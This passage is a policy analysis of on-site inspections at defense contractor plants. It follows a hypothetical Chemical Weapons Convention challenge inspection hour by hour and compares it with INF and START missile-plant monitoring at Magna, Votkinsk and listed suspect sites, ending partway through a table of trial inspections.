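Britain, Australia, Japan and the United States made a joint proposal on challenge inspections on July 15, 1991. In Hansard (1991), a British minister still called "intrusive" inspections an essential part of the future treaty.

The negotiators eventually left out the right of refusal, but they let the host manage access inside the site and take up to about five days to admit inspectors after learning the location. Asada regards the delay and managed access as concessions needed to balance verification against secrecy. The Department of the Navy still described challenge inspections as "anytime – anywhere" in 2018. That is a fair description of the sites the OPCW can inspect, but it is much less accurate about what inspectors will see there.

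## A challenge inspection hour by hour

In a challenge inspection, the two sides negotiate access under deadlines, most of which run from when the inspectors land. Suppose a foreign government suspects that Tarn Valley is making nerve agent in Building 5, the windowless satellite hall, and asks the OPCW to inspect the site. The inspectors land at 8 a.m. on a Monday.

There is little experience to draw on. According to BIS, no challenge inspection had taken place anywhere by May 2006. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described a request as uncharted territory. Tucker's workshop used a hypothetical case in which 30 inspectors visited a 700-acre chemical complex in a fictional country.

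### The request and the vote to stop it

The accusing government could first ask for an explanation under the Convention's clarification procedure. The United States would then have ten days to answer, and BIS would give the company five working days to supply any information needed. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general said that some members had sought clarification from Sudan over reports of chemical weapons there, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道*, 2026).

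Developing countries have argued that a challenge inspection should be a last resort, after clarification has failed. Asada concludes that the treaty doesn't require this, since members only "should, whenever possible" try to clarify the matter first. Asking first is more polite, but it gives a guilty country time to remove evidence.

A request for a challenge inspection names the country to be inspected, the airport where inspectors will arrive, the size and type of site, the suspected violation and the requesting country's observer. It must include the information behind the suspicion, but the Convention sets no standard of proof. The requesting country can withhold the site's location until shortly before the OPCW has to notify the United States, so American officials might learn that an inspection is coming before they know where.

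The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request. It must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention, and three-quarters of all its members, or 31, must vote to stop the inspection. The United States and the state requesting the inspection may not take part, so if both have seats, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed. The inspection also proceeds if the council doesn't meet, and participants in Tucker's workshop doubted in 2002 that every delegate could reach The Hague and get instructions in time.

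### Notice and landing

The OPCW must give the United States the location at least 12 hours before the team is due at Washington Dulles International Airport, which here means by 8 p.m. on Sunday. The State Department decides when to tell the company. If it does so immediately and the company takes its full four hours to answer the request for consent, BIS will not know until midnight whether the government needs a warrant. The notice also offers the company a free advance team to help it prepare, if one is available.

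In this timeline, the company consents. When the inspectors land, they hand over their mandate, which is the director-general's written instructions for the inspection. The team may not include citizens of the United States or the accusing country. In the workshop's case, four inspectors landed first and the other 26 came the next day because the flights were nearly full. The host counted the hours from when the first four arrived.

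The workshop's team brought about six metric tons of equipment, including a chemical analyzer, X-ray equipment and cameras. American equipment inspectors would want to confirm that each item was an approved model, because an unapproved one might collect more than the Convention allows. Checking everything could take four to six hours. The two sides can discuss the boundary in the meantime, but the host may insist that nobody leave the airport until the whole team has arrived and the check is finished.

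These are the latest times for each step, in hours from landing. They combine the limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention with BIS's timeline for companies:

| Step | Declared site, requested boundary accepted | Declared site, different boundary agreed at Dulles | Undeclared site, no agreement on the boundary | Time at Tarn Valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW notifies the United States | −12 | −12 | −12 | Sunday, 8 p.m. |
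| Inspectors land | 0 | 0 | 0 | Monday, 8 a.m. |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 | 12 | 12 | Monday, 8 p.m. |
| Host proposes a different boundary | Not needed | 24 | 24 | Tuesday, 8 a.m. |
| Inspectors reach the site | 24 | 36 | 36 | Tuesday, 8 p.m. |
| Boundary becomes final | 24 | 36 | 108 | Friday, 8 p.m. |
| Inspectors enter | 27 | 39 | 108 | Friday, 8 p.m. |
| Inspection ends | 111 | 123 | 192 | Tuesday, 8 a.m. |

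In the longest case, the inspectors reach the site at hour 36, argue about the boundary for the 72 hours allowed, and enter at hour 108. They then have up to 84 hours inside, so the inspection ends by hour 192. An inspection of an undeclared site can last that long even if everyone accepts the boundary at Dulles, because the host still has until hour 108 to let the inspectors in. If the host admits them at hour 48, the inspection ends by hour 132.

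A declared site has much less time. The inspectors must arrive within 24 hours if the requested boundary fits the declared one, and they enter after a briefing of at most three hours. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, so it ends by hour 111 (24 + 3 + 84). The Convention's definition of a declared facility for this purpose excludes plants declared only for unlisted organic chemicals, so they appear to follow the longer schedule.

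### Drawing the perimeter

The mandate includes a requested perimeter, the boundary proposed by the state requesting the inspection. This perimeter must run at least 10 meters outside any building or other structure and must not cut through an existing security enclosure. If the requesting state wants to include a fenced area, the perimeter must also run at least 10 meters outside the fence. The inspectors redraw any perimeter that breaks these rules.

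The 10-meter rule seems to prevent anyone from drawing a line between two buildings less than 20 meters apart, since the line would be too close to at least one of them. If the yard between Tarn Valley's satellite hall and its warehouse is 15 meters wide, the accuser can't ask for one building without the other.

Suppose the request covers the whole site, and the fence is a 300-by-200-meter rectangle. The requested perimeter, drawn 10 meters outside the fence, measures 320 by 220 meters. The host team has until hour 24 to propose an alternative perimeter, which must contain all of the requested one.

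The contractor might want a larger area because inspectors can work outside the perimeter from the moment they arrive. In a band up to 50 meters wide around it, they may point instruments inward and take samples of air, soil and wastewater. If the north wall of Building 5 is 15 meters inside the fence and the requested line is 10 meters outside it, an inspector standing on the line would be 25 meters from the wall and the drain beside it. Moving the line out another 40 meters would increase the distance to 65 meters.

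The larger rectangle would be 400 by 300 meters, about 70 percent bigger in area. The inspectors might object that this gives the company more places to hide things. The Convention expects the two lines to have a close relationship, and the host should meet at least two of these tests:

- The alternative does not cover a significantly greater area.
- It runs a short, uniform distance from the requested line.
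- At least part of the requested line is visible from it.

The 40-meter move probably fails the first test. It might still pass the other two, if the inspectors accept that 40 meters is short.

A larger perimeter can also bring in new landowners. According to Tucker's workshop, if an American site has several owners who all refuse entry, the government needs a separate warrant for each. A host team that moved the perimeter onto a neighboring farm might need the farmer's consent as well as the company's. The 50-meter band could cause the same problem even if the perimeter didn't move.

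If there is no agreement by hour 24, the host must take the inspectors to its alternative perimeter by hour 36. The inspectors can use satellite positioning and local landmarks to confirm the location. If 72 more hours of talks there bring no agreement, the alternative becomes the final perimeter. The host can therefore get its preferred boundary by waiting, but it must still give access within the requested perimeter by hour 108.

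### Watching what leaves

From hour 12, the host must record every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter. It can use traffic logs, photographs or video, or let some of the inspectors do the recording. This is simple at Tarn Valley, which has only one gate. But the Convention requires no record for the first 24 hours after the notice, from Sunday evening to Monday evening, and for the next 24 hours the host's own record may be the only one.

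Tucker reports that in 2002 the OPCW considered a host's record "utterly lacking in credibility", and Asada calls it meaningless if the country intends to conceal a violation. This criticism is weaker when a private plant's owner has deceived the government, because the American officials at the gate would then have good reason to keep an honest log. The company could also have its guards record vehicles from the moment it receives notice, which would fill part of the gap but would not satisfy a determined skeptic.

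Once the inspectors arrive, they take over at the gate and may go under escort anywhere else on the perimeter to look for other exits. Keeping two inspectors at the gate at all times in eight-hour shifts takes six people a day. This is easy for a team of 30 but difficult for a team of ten, the usual size in trial inspections.

The inspectors may examine vehicles that leave, but only under managed access. They may not search people, vehicles coming in, or employees' own cars going out. In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. This was reasonable if they were looking for bulk chemicals, but it would have missed a flask or a notebook.

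Suppose a truck is due to take a crated satellite from Tarn Valley to its launch site on Wednesday. Monitoring must not unreasonably hamper or delay the site's normal work, so the truck can leave. The inspectors can ask to see inside the truck, and if the crate stays closed, the host can offer the weight and an outside swab instead, as its plan provides. The Department of the Navy (2018) likewise does not normally expect a ship or aircraft to delay its departure just for an inspection.

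### Who does what

At Tarn Valley, the Host Team Leader comes from the Commerce Department. This official negotiates the perimeter and access with the inspectors after consulting the company, and can agree to extend the inspection. DTRA supports Commerce at the airport and provides escorts, who stay with the inspectors and their observer throughout. The plant's staff give the briefing, open doors, find records and explain what the equipment does. If the inspectors want a sample, an employee can take it in their presence and hand it to the Host Team Leader, who releases it to the inspectors.

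The Navy's instruction is for its own bases, ships and aircraft, and it assigns several jobs that a private company would have to arrange for itself:

| Job | At a Navy base | At Tarn Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the site at the airport | A Navy point-of-entry team supports the site's representative | The company needs someone with authority at Dulles or on the telephone |
| Help the site prepare | The Navy sends an assistance team, which it calls a Tiger Team | BIS sends an advance team if one is available; the defense customer may arrange DTIRP help |
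| Control the site | The commanding officer keeps command | The manager runs the plant, but the Host Team Leader negotiates access |
| Protect secret programs | Navy program managers and its special access office | The customers' program offices, working with the company |
| Watch for spying | The Naval Criminal Investigative Service | The FBI agent on the host team and any specialists the customer arranges |
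| Deal with reporters | The Navy's public affairs office | The company's press staff, in coordination with the government |

The commanding officer's clearest advantage over the plant manager is the authority to order a unit to move equipment or open a building, since the unit and the equipment both belong to the Navy. A manager at Tarn Valley might need permission from three customers to move what is in the warehouse.

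### The argument over the 108 hours

The Convention requires the host to let the inspectors inside the requested perimeter "as soon as possible", and no later than hour 108. At Tucker's workshop, participants described the 108 hours as both a right and a guideline. The Defense Department considered them an absolute right, implying that the United States may use all of them if needed. The workshop's proceedings call this position "a matter of some controversy".

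The department takes this position because officials may need several days to find out who owns a site, obtain an accurate map and protect secrets unrelated to chemicals. At Tarn Valley, staff must move the satellite into its inner bay and get the program security officer's approval for the route. If they open the hall too early, an inspector could see the satellite's shape, and they would have no way to undo the disclosure.

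The main objection is that a guilty host could have 120 hours from the notice to remove evidence before anyone enters. The wording also seems to count against an absolute right to the full 108 hours, because "as soon as possible" would mean little if a site that was ready on Wednesday could wait until Friday. The 108 hours are better read as an outer limit for sites that need them.

How much the delay helps a cheater depends on what there is to hide. An employee could drive out with a few flasks or notebooks on Sunday night, so admitting the inspectors on Tuesday instead of Friday would make little difference. Filled shells would need a truck, and after Tuesday evening the truck would have to pass the inspectors at the gate. The extra three days would be most useful for dismantling equipment and scrubbing pipes. But the expert Asada quoted noted that scrubbed vessels can still hold traces,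 so this might fail if the inspectors can reach the right vessel.

Delay can also hurt an innocent host. Waiting until the last hour will not look cooperative in the inspectors' report. If the United States always takes the full 108 hours, it will find it hard to complain when a country it has accused does the same.

The host team could open most of Tarn Valley early and keep Building 5 closed until it is ready. If the inspectors enter Buildings 2, 3 and 4 at hour 40, the 84-hour inspection period would presumably start then and end at hour 124. Opening Building 5 at hour 108 would leave them only 16 hours in the building they most want to see. The inspectors would be wise to accept this plan only if the host agrees in advance to extend the inspection.

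The Host Team Leader, not the Defense Department, would make the final decision at Tarn Valley. Department officials would need to persuade the leader that the satellite hall could not safely open any sooner.

### Inside the perimeter

Before the inspectors enter, the company briefs them for up to three hours. It must provide a map or sketch, drawn to scale, showing every structure on the site, and explain the layout, the safety rules, and which staff and records are available. It can also point out areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. According to Tucker's workshop, the chemical industry gave some of the best briefings during routine inspections, while those at American military sites during exercises were among the worst, because the hosts tended to say as little as possible. Withholding information in the briefing does little to protect secrets if the inspectors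 then ask about every building.

After the briefing, the inspectors write an initial plan in which they list the areas they want to see and state whether they will split into groups. They must show it to the host and the site, but it doesn't have to cover the whole visit. The workshop recommended a specific list of buildings for the first day and a more general plan for later days, so that the company could not predict every move.

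The 84 hours run continuously, through nights and weekends. If Tarn Valley's inspection runs from 8 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Tuesday, it includes only one ordinary working day. It would have included three if the host had opened the site at 8 a.m. on Wednesday. BIS tries to keep inspections within ordinary working hours, but its rules allow work at any time, so the company needs escorts and technical staff for the night shifts too.

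The company may want to send everyone else home, as the host did in the workshop's case, keeping only the manager of the complex on site. This made it easier for the inspectors to move around, but staff had trouble finding the keys to several buildings, and the inspectors had almost nobody to interview.

The inspectors need four to six hours to set up their laboratory, and should take samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends if they want results before they leave. At Tarn Valley, the sampling deadline is 8 a.m. on Sunday, 36 hours after entry. If the host spends the first day and a half negotiating over the drain behind Building 5, the results might not be ready before the inspection ends. The inspectors could then ask for more time or send the sample to an outside laboratory.

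The inspectors can review records relevant to the accusation. Before they see a document, the host team checks it and gives it an OPCW classification, which determines how the OPCW must protect it. This marking does not override American classification, so a Secret drawing remains off limits. BIS requires both sides to sign a log whenever one gives the other a record, and records stay at the site unless the host team agrees otherwise. In 2002, the OPCW allowed only instant film cameras because digital images were too easy to alter. Each side received a copy of every picture.

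The accusing country may send an observer, who can be its own citizen or someone from a third country. The observer can contact the accusing country's embassy throughout the inspection and can advise the inspectors, who must keep the observer informed of their findings. For a cleared plant, the observer may be more worrying than the inspectors, because the observer is not bound by the OPCW's confidentiality rules and works for a government that may be hostile.

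The United States can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. It can also admit the observer to the country and limit what they see at the site. This backfired in a British practice inspection, where the observer had a list of intelligence targets and the hosts confined them to a small room. The observer called a press conference to accuse the hosts of hiding essential information. At Tarn Valley, the host could let the observer watch the sampling and attend the daily meetings but keep them out of Building 5. That should let the observer judge whether the inspectors are being thorough.

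### The report

Before the inspectors leave, they may go over their preliminary findings with the host team and the company. This is the company's best chance to correct a mistake, such as a misread label, while everyone can still go and check it. The inspectors have 72 hours after returning to their headquarters to submit a preliminary report to the director-general, who sends it to the United States, the accuser and the Executive Council.

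A draft of the final report must reach the United States within 20 days of the end of the inspection. American officials can ask the OPCW not to share confidential information outside its staff if the information is unrelated to chemical weapons. They can also propose changes, which the OPCW considers but can reject. The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection, which can leave only ten days for comments and corrections. Tucker's workshop expected a report of a few hundred pages.

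BIS promises to send the company the final report and consider its comments, but the company has no right to change the text. Every member of the Convention receives the report, though the OPCW keeps detailed information about the accusation in a protected appendix. Tarn Valley's staff should therefore check the main text for harmless-looking details, such as the size of a door or the number of crates, that could reveal something about the satellite.

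The Executive Council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must consider whether that state should pay some of the costs. The Convention's article on challenge inspections does not mention the company's losses.

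## Inspections of missile plants under the strategic arms treaties

The Soviet-American arms treaties limited missiles, launchers and bombers, which are large, easy to count and of a size that each side had declared. Negotiators could therefore tie access to size, whereas an inspector looking for nerve agent at Tarn Valley has a reason to ask about every cupboard. Under the missile treaties, inspectors could look inside a crate, truck or building only if it was big enough to hold something the treaty banned or limited. The plant did not have to open anything smaller or explain what was in it.

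Most of the places these inspectors visited were military bases. Factories mattered mainly because some missiles are mobile. A satellite can photograph a silo, but a missile on a truck or train can be hidden, so the best place to count mobile missiles is the gate of the factory that makes them. When the START inspections began, Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency told reporters that mobile missiles were central to verifying that treaty.

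### Thirteen years at the gate in Magna

The INF Treaty took effect on June 1, 1988, and banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. The Soviet Union planned to keep assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile, at Votkinsk in the Urals. The SS-25's first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, which the same plant had made, so the United States wanted inspectors at the gate to tell the two missiles apart. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* notes that the American side was particularly insistent on this kind of monitoring.

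In return, the Soviet Union got an inspection post at an American plant. The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, so the two sides settled on a former production site, Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile from 1982 until June 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the On-Site Inspection Agency's official history, each side could station up to 30 resident inspectors at the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter and check what left, but they could not enter the plant.

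Preparing for the inspectors took about five months. Plant No. 1 was one of several rocket-motor plants in a large complex called the Bacchus Works. It was still busy with other work, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. According to the official history posted by the Federation of American Scientists, the agency and Hercules had a nine-foot double fence, two miles long, built around the 185 acres where the company had produced the Pershing motors. The fence gave the inspectors a perimeter to watch and kept the rest of the Bacchus Works outside the inspection. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, or the first stage of a Pershing II, had to leave by a single new road. Smaller vehicles could also use two other exits, which the inspectors watched.

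The agency gave the Soviet side diagrams of the roads and perimeter and photographs of the types of vehicle it would see, which probably prevented some arguments at the gate. All employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and security. General Lajoie, who ran the agency, praised the company's cooperation "after a difficult start" and said that American escorts would make sure the inspectors "do what they have to, but no more."

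The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* calls Magna the only American defense plant ever to come under continuous inspection by Soviet personnel. According to the same chapter, one of the first Soviet officials to visit, in February 1988, was Vladimir Sadovnikov. He headed the Votkinsk production association, and his own plant was about to receive American inspectors.

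Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived at Magna with a team of 22 on July 2. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* reports that he delayed the start until July 5 out of respect for the Fourth of July. The inspectors then worked in 24-hour shifts and walked the fence at random times.

The inspectors observed or inspected every vehicle that left. If a vehicle was large enough to hold a Pershing II first stage, the American side had to declare it and send it down the portal road. The inspectors then used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was both more than 3.68 meters long and more than 1.02 meters in diameter. A crate five meters long but 90 centimeters wide could therefore leave. So could a crate 1.2 meters wide and 3.5 meters long, until December 1989, when the two governments reduced the length limit to 3.25 meters.

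The inspectors could also examine large rocket motors that had left the plant. They did this in a shelter by the gate, wearing anti-static suits, with American escorts and a linguist present. The treaty allowed each side to install scales and a machine for imaging the inside of closed containers. The Soviet side chose not to install the imaging machine at Magna, so the inspectors relied on their eyes, measuring tools, traffic sensors and closed-circuit television.

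These arrangements protected the designs of Hercules' other products fairly well, but they could not hide the traffic. If traffic stayed at its 1988 level, the inspectors watched roughly 300,000 vehicles leave over 13 years. They could have learned how often the company shipped large motors, and perhaps when a program was speeding up or slowing down.

Long-term residents also have far more contact with local people than inspectors who leave after a day. The American government had a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court built for the inspectors, at Soviet expense, in West Jordan, about eight miles from Magna. Local clubs and businesses invited the inspectors to speak, and the inspectors were keen on sports events. The agency's staff drove them to every event, stayed with them, and did not allow them to visit private homes.

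### What the two sides argued about

In the first weeks, Samarin met the American commander daily to discuss inspection procedures, building work and housing. Some questions took more than a year to settle. American officials judged each question by what the treaty required and by how the Soviet Union was treating the American inspectors at Votkinsk. The two officers who took turns commanding the American post there often flew to Magna to see how the Soviet team was faring.

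Problems that the staff could not settle on site went to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva. Portal monitoring was one of its main topics for 18 months. An agreement signed on December 21, 1989, then set the details, including the number of exits, the procedure for every departing vehicle, the routes and radios for perimeter patrols, and how the host had to present missile stages for measurement.

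The most serious dispute described in the history was at Votkinsk, over the installation and first use of CargoScan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy. CargoScan was an American X-ray machine that measured the second stage of a missile inside its closed railcar. It was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after monitoring began. Votkinsk was harder to monitor than Magna because it still made missiles that resembled the banned ones, and inspectors could not tell them apart with a tape measure on the outside of a canister.

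Monitoring ended at both plants on May 31, 2001, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. By then, the inspectors at Magna had been guarding against the return of a missile class eliminated a decade earlier. Harahan's full official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019), records that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991.

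Magna is good evidence that a private plant can keep working for years with a rival power's inspectors at its gate, but weaker evidence that it can keep its secrets safe. The history covers only the first three years, and the agency that published it was responsible for the escorts and would have had little reason to publicize a leak. The inspectors also had few grounds for suspicion because Hercules had stopped making the banned motors before they arrived.

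### One-time visits to other contractors

In July and August 1988, each side also carried out baseline inspections to check the other's declared numbers of missiles and equipment. Soviet teams made 31 of these inspections at 21 American missile sites and related facilities, according to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that 70 Soviet inspectors had taken up positions at six sites in four western states. The sites included Magna and at least one contractor's plant, the General Dynamics plant in San Diego. The other four were Army and Air Force sites. The On-Site Inspection Agency had held a full rehearsal before the first teams came, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* reported that it went smoothly.

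### The agreed list of suspect sites

Inspectors at a factory gate cannot detect missiles that workers are assembling somewhere else. START I, which took effect on December 5, 1994, therefore added short-notice inspections of plants that might be able to secretly assemble mobile intercontinental missiles or their first stages. The treaty called these suspect-site inspections, although the inspecting side did not need any evidence against the plant.

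The two sides agreed on the list of plants in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States*, an official list from December 1997, includes three American suspect sites: Aerojet's plant in Sacramento, California; Hill Air Force Base in Utah; and the Hercules plant in Magna, which by then belonged to Alliant. The right to inspect these sites began in May 1995, 165 days after the treaty took effect. Russian inspectors could then ask to enter buildings in Magna that their colleagues had been watching from outside for almost seven years.

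Other companies could join the list later in two ways, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the American government's explanation of the inspection rules. A plant without resident monitors might begin making ballistic missiles at least as large as a mobile intercontinental missile, or a previously monitored plant might stop making mobile missiles. No plant could receive more than two suspect-site inspections a year, and these counted toward a yearly total of 15 that also covered routine checks of data at military sites.

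The inspections relied partly on surprise. Under the State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice before its team landed. The notice named the airport and the inspectors but not the site. The team named the site between 4 and 24 hours after its scheduled arrival, and the host then had nine hours to get the inspectors there.

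The American government had at least 20 hours' warning that an inspection was coming, but the chosen plant could have nine hours or less. A sensible company on the list would have started preparing whenever a team was on its way. The host had to stop anything large enough to hold a missile stage from leaving the site, starting one hour after the time set for naming it.

An inspection team usually had no more than ten members. They received a briefing of up to an hour and then had 24 hours to inspect, which could be extended by eight hours if the escort agreed. They had to put all questions to plant staff through the escorts, some of whom had to come from the plant. Only escorts could use cameras. If a question remained about an object or building, an escort took two photographs of it, and each side kept one. The inspectors had much the same immunities as diplomats, so the host could not read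 their notes.

### What an inspector could measure, uncover or enter

The State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists the equipment for an American inspection team under START, beginning with five 30-meter tape measures and ten 3-meter ones. Most of what an inspector could see at a plant depended on measurements made with these tapes.

An object or space counted as large enough to hold a missile or stage if its dimensions were at least 97 percent of those the other side had declared. Inspectors had to compare it with each relevant item separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that one stage is 8 meters long and 2 meters wide and another is 10 meters long and 1.5 meters wide. The thresholds are 7.76 by 1.94 meters for the first stage and 9.7 by 1.46 meters for the second. A crate measuring 9 by 1.8 meters is too narrow for the first stage and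 too short for the second, so it stays closed. A crate measuring 8 by 2.1 meters could hold the first stage, so the host has to show that it doesn't.

The negotiators also had to prevent a plant from hiding a rocket motor in a crate slightly too short for a complete stage. The Soviet side agreed to let inspectors look for these motors but refused, for political reasons, to state this aim in the treaty. The treaty therefore sets the threshold at an "agreed percentage" of the stage's length, a phrase the American analysis calls a euphemism.

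The rules for covered objects are in the State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*. Shrouding was acceptable, and the escort chose how to satisfy the inspectors:

| What the inspectors found | First check the escort could offer | If it was too small for a missile or stage | If it was large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A covered object | Measure it with the cover on | The cover stayed on | The escort lifted part of the cover, or all of it if necessary |
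| A closed container | Measure the outside | It stayed closed | The escort opened it and, if doubt remained, took out the contents |
| A vehicle | Measure the enclosed space or its doors | It stayed closed | Inspectors viewed the whole interior from a place the escort chose |
| A building or partitioned room | Measure the space or its doors | Inspectors did not look inside | Inspectors viewed the whole interior from a place the escort chose |

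If inspectors looked into a building and saw a large crate or another covered object, they went through the same steps for that item.

The rule about doors was especially useful to a company with secrets, because inspectors had no right to look inside a hall, however large, if no missile stage would fit through its doors. If Tarn Valley had been on the START list, its materials laboratory would probably have stayed closed to inspectors because it needs only ordinary doors. The satellite hall would have been harder to protect because its loading door has to be big enough for a crated satellite. If a missile stage would fit through that door too, inspectors could have viewed the whole interior. They could not have demanded to know what a satellite did, but they might have seen its outline while checking that it was not a missile.

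Site diagrams also revealed little about a plant. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex J. Other Requirements*, a company plant's diagram had to show the structures used for declared items, along with any other structures that were intended for such items and large enough to hold them. It could leave out buildings whose entrances were too small for the items. The other side could not publish the diagram.

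Governments could also shrink a site. The State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)* (2002) records that in June 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed on a new boundary for the Sacramento suspect site. The excluded parts were no longer open to inspection unless they fell within another inspection site. A contractor in a similar position could ask the U.S. government to propose such a change but could not make it alone. The Sacramento change took effect more than 15 months after the date on the new map.

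### An unused gate and visits by agreement

START also provided for portal monitoring at plants that assembled mobile intercontinental missiles. The American plant was Thiokol's in Promontory, Utah, which assembled the Peacekeeper, a missile the treaty treated as mobile. Russia could have stationed up to 30 monitors there but never did, possibly in part because the side that sent monitors had to pay for almost everything they needed. Russia's right to station them ended on April 27, 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that production had stopped.

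START's rules at such a gate were a little more protective than the INF Treaty's. START did not allow imaging machines. It also let a government reject a proposed monitor for any reason, whereas the government could reject a proposed inspector only for a criminal charge or conviction, or a past expulsion. According to the American analysis, inspectors were less of a counterintelligence concern than monitors because they spent less time in the country and had less freedom of movement.

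If one side suspected a plant that was not on any list, it had to ask for a "visit with special right of access." According to the State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, that side requested a special session of the treaty's joint commission and could propose a visit. The other side had seven days to respond. It could accept, suggest a different way to settle the matter or simply agree to meet, but the procedure did not oblige it to open the plant. The session could last up to 30 days.

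### New START and the end of inspections

New START, which took effect on February 5, 2011, kept inspectors out of missile factories. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the Bush administration had already agreed to end the monitoring at Votkinsk, and Russia rejected American attempts to restore it. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite. The treaty also dropped the list of suspect sites. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year (Axios, *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty*, 2023), but these took place at declared bases and support sites.

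Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation expected would help the United States track each Russian weapon. An American missile maker's main task under the treaty was probably keeping records to help its government account for each missile. The company no longer needed a plan for Russian visitors on the factory floor.

Critics thought this gave up too much. The Heritage Foundation's *New START: Potemkin Village Verification* lists the many types of inspection that START had provided. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied, in effect, that data exchanges, identifiers and visits to bases would still reveal any violation large enough to matter militarily. The disagreement is about missiles that a country never declares. They would have no identifier to check and might never go near an inspected base, so monitors at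 the factory gate would have had the best chance of seeing them. But gate monitors could also miss missiles built at a second, secret plant.

The inspections stopped in March 2020, well before the treaty ended, when both governments paused them because of the pandemic. American officials were ready to resume by June 2022, but Russia refused, according to The Washington Times (2023). NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the New START Treaty* (2023) dates Russia's refusal to allow inspections on its territory to August 2022. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty. *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* recounts that President Putin suspended Russia's participation weeks later.

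New START expired on February 5, 2026, almost six years after its last inspections. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), and the two governments had used it in 2021. The INF Treaty had already lapsed in August 2019, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records.

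No treaty had replaced New START by December 2026, and no American missile plant currently has to admit Russian inspectors. A future treaty could bring inspectors back, but the people who ran the gate at Magna last did that work 25 years ago.

### How the missile rules differ from the chemical ones

The table compares the two kinds of missile-plant inspection with a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

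| | INF monitoring at Magna | START suspect-site inspection | Chemical challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sites | One plant's fence and exits | Three listed sites, two of them company plants | Any site |
| Notice | None, since the inspectors were always there | 16 hours before landing; site named 4 to 24 hours after arrival | 12 hours before landing, with the site named |
| Time until inspectors enter | They never entered | About 10 hours after they named the site | Up to 108 hours after landing |
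| Inspectors | Up to 30 Soviet, later Russian, residents | Usually up to 10, from Russia or another former Soviet treaty party | An OPCW team with no citizens of the United States or the accusing country |
| Reciprocity | American inspectors at Votkinsk | The same rights at the other side's listed plants | Every member accepts the same duty, but there is no paired visit |
| What the plant must reveal | Large loads as they leave | Large objects, and spaces that could hold them | Enough, place by place, to resolve the suspicion |

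Plants had much less time to prepare under START than they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though START inspectors came from the country with the most to gain from American missile secrets. This was tolerable because the size rule let company staff measure every door and crate years in advance and know which ones inspectors could ask about, which left much less to negotiate when the inspectors arrived. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, staff cannot know in advance which rooms will interest the inspectors or how much evidence will satisfy them, so part of the 108 hours goes to working that out.

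The size rule works only if the banned object has a minimum size that both sides know. It would not have helped inspectors find a guidance computer or a new fuel, and the missile treaties did not require them to look for either at these plants. The rule also depends on accurate declarations, because a missile smaller than any on the list could have passed through the gate in Magna in a closed crate that inspectors had no right to open.

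Reciprocity discouraged some of the conduct that the chemical treaty controls with detailed rules. If American escorts had been petty at Magna, American inspectors at Votkinsk could have expected the same treatment, and Soviet officials faced the same risk. A company under a challenge inspection has no such leverage, because the accusing country may have no comparable plant and the OPCW's inspectors have no factories to protect.

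## What trials and real inspections have shown

Supporters of treaty inspections often claim that a site that prepares can prove its compliance without losing its secrets. Thränert and Tucker (2007) write in *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons*, a review of the Chemical Weapons Convention's first ten years, that numerous trial inspections have demonstrated this. The claim rests on four premises: inspectors can get the facts they need without learning the secrets, the site can get ready in time, any information that still leaks is a tolerable loss, and whatever stays closed is too little to hide a violation. The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, but the evidence that a violation could not be hidden is much weaker.

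### The practice inspections

While diplomats were negotiating the Convention in Geneva, several governments tested the draft rules at sites in their own countries and reported the results.

| Trial | Site | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, February 1989 | A chemical plant that made about 30 products by turns | Routine inspection of one Schedule 2 chemical |
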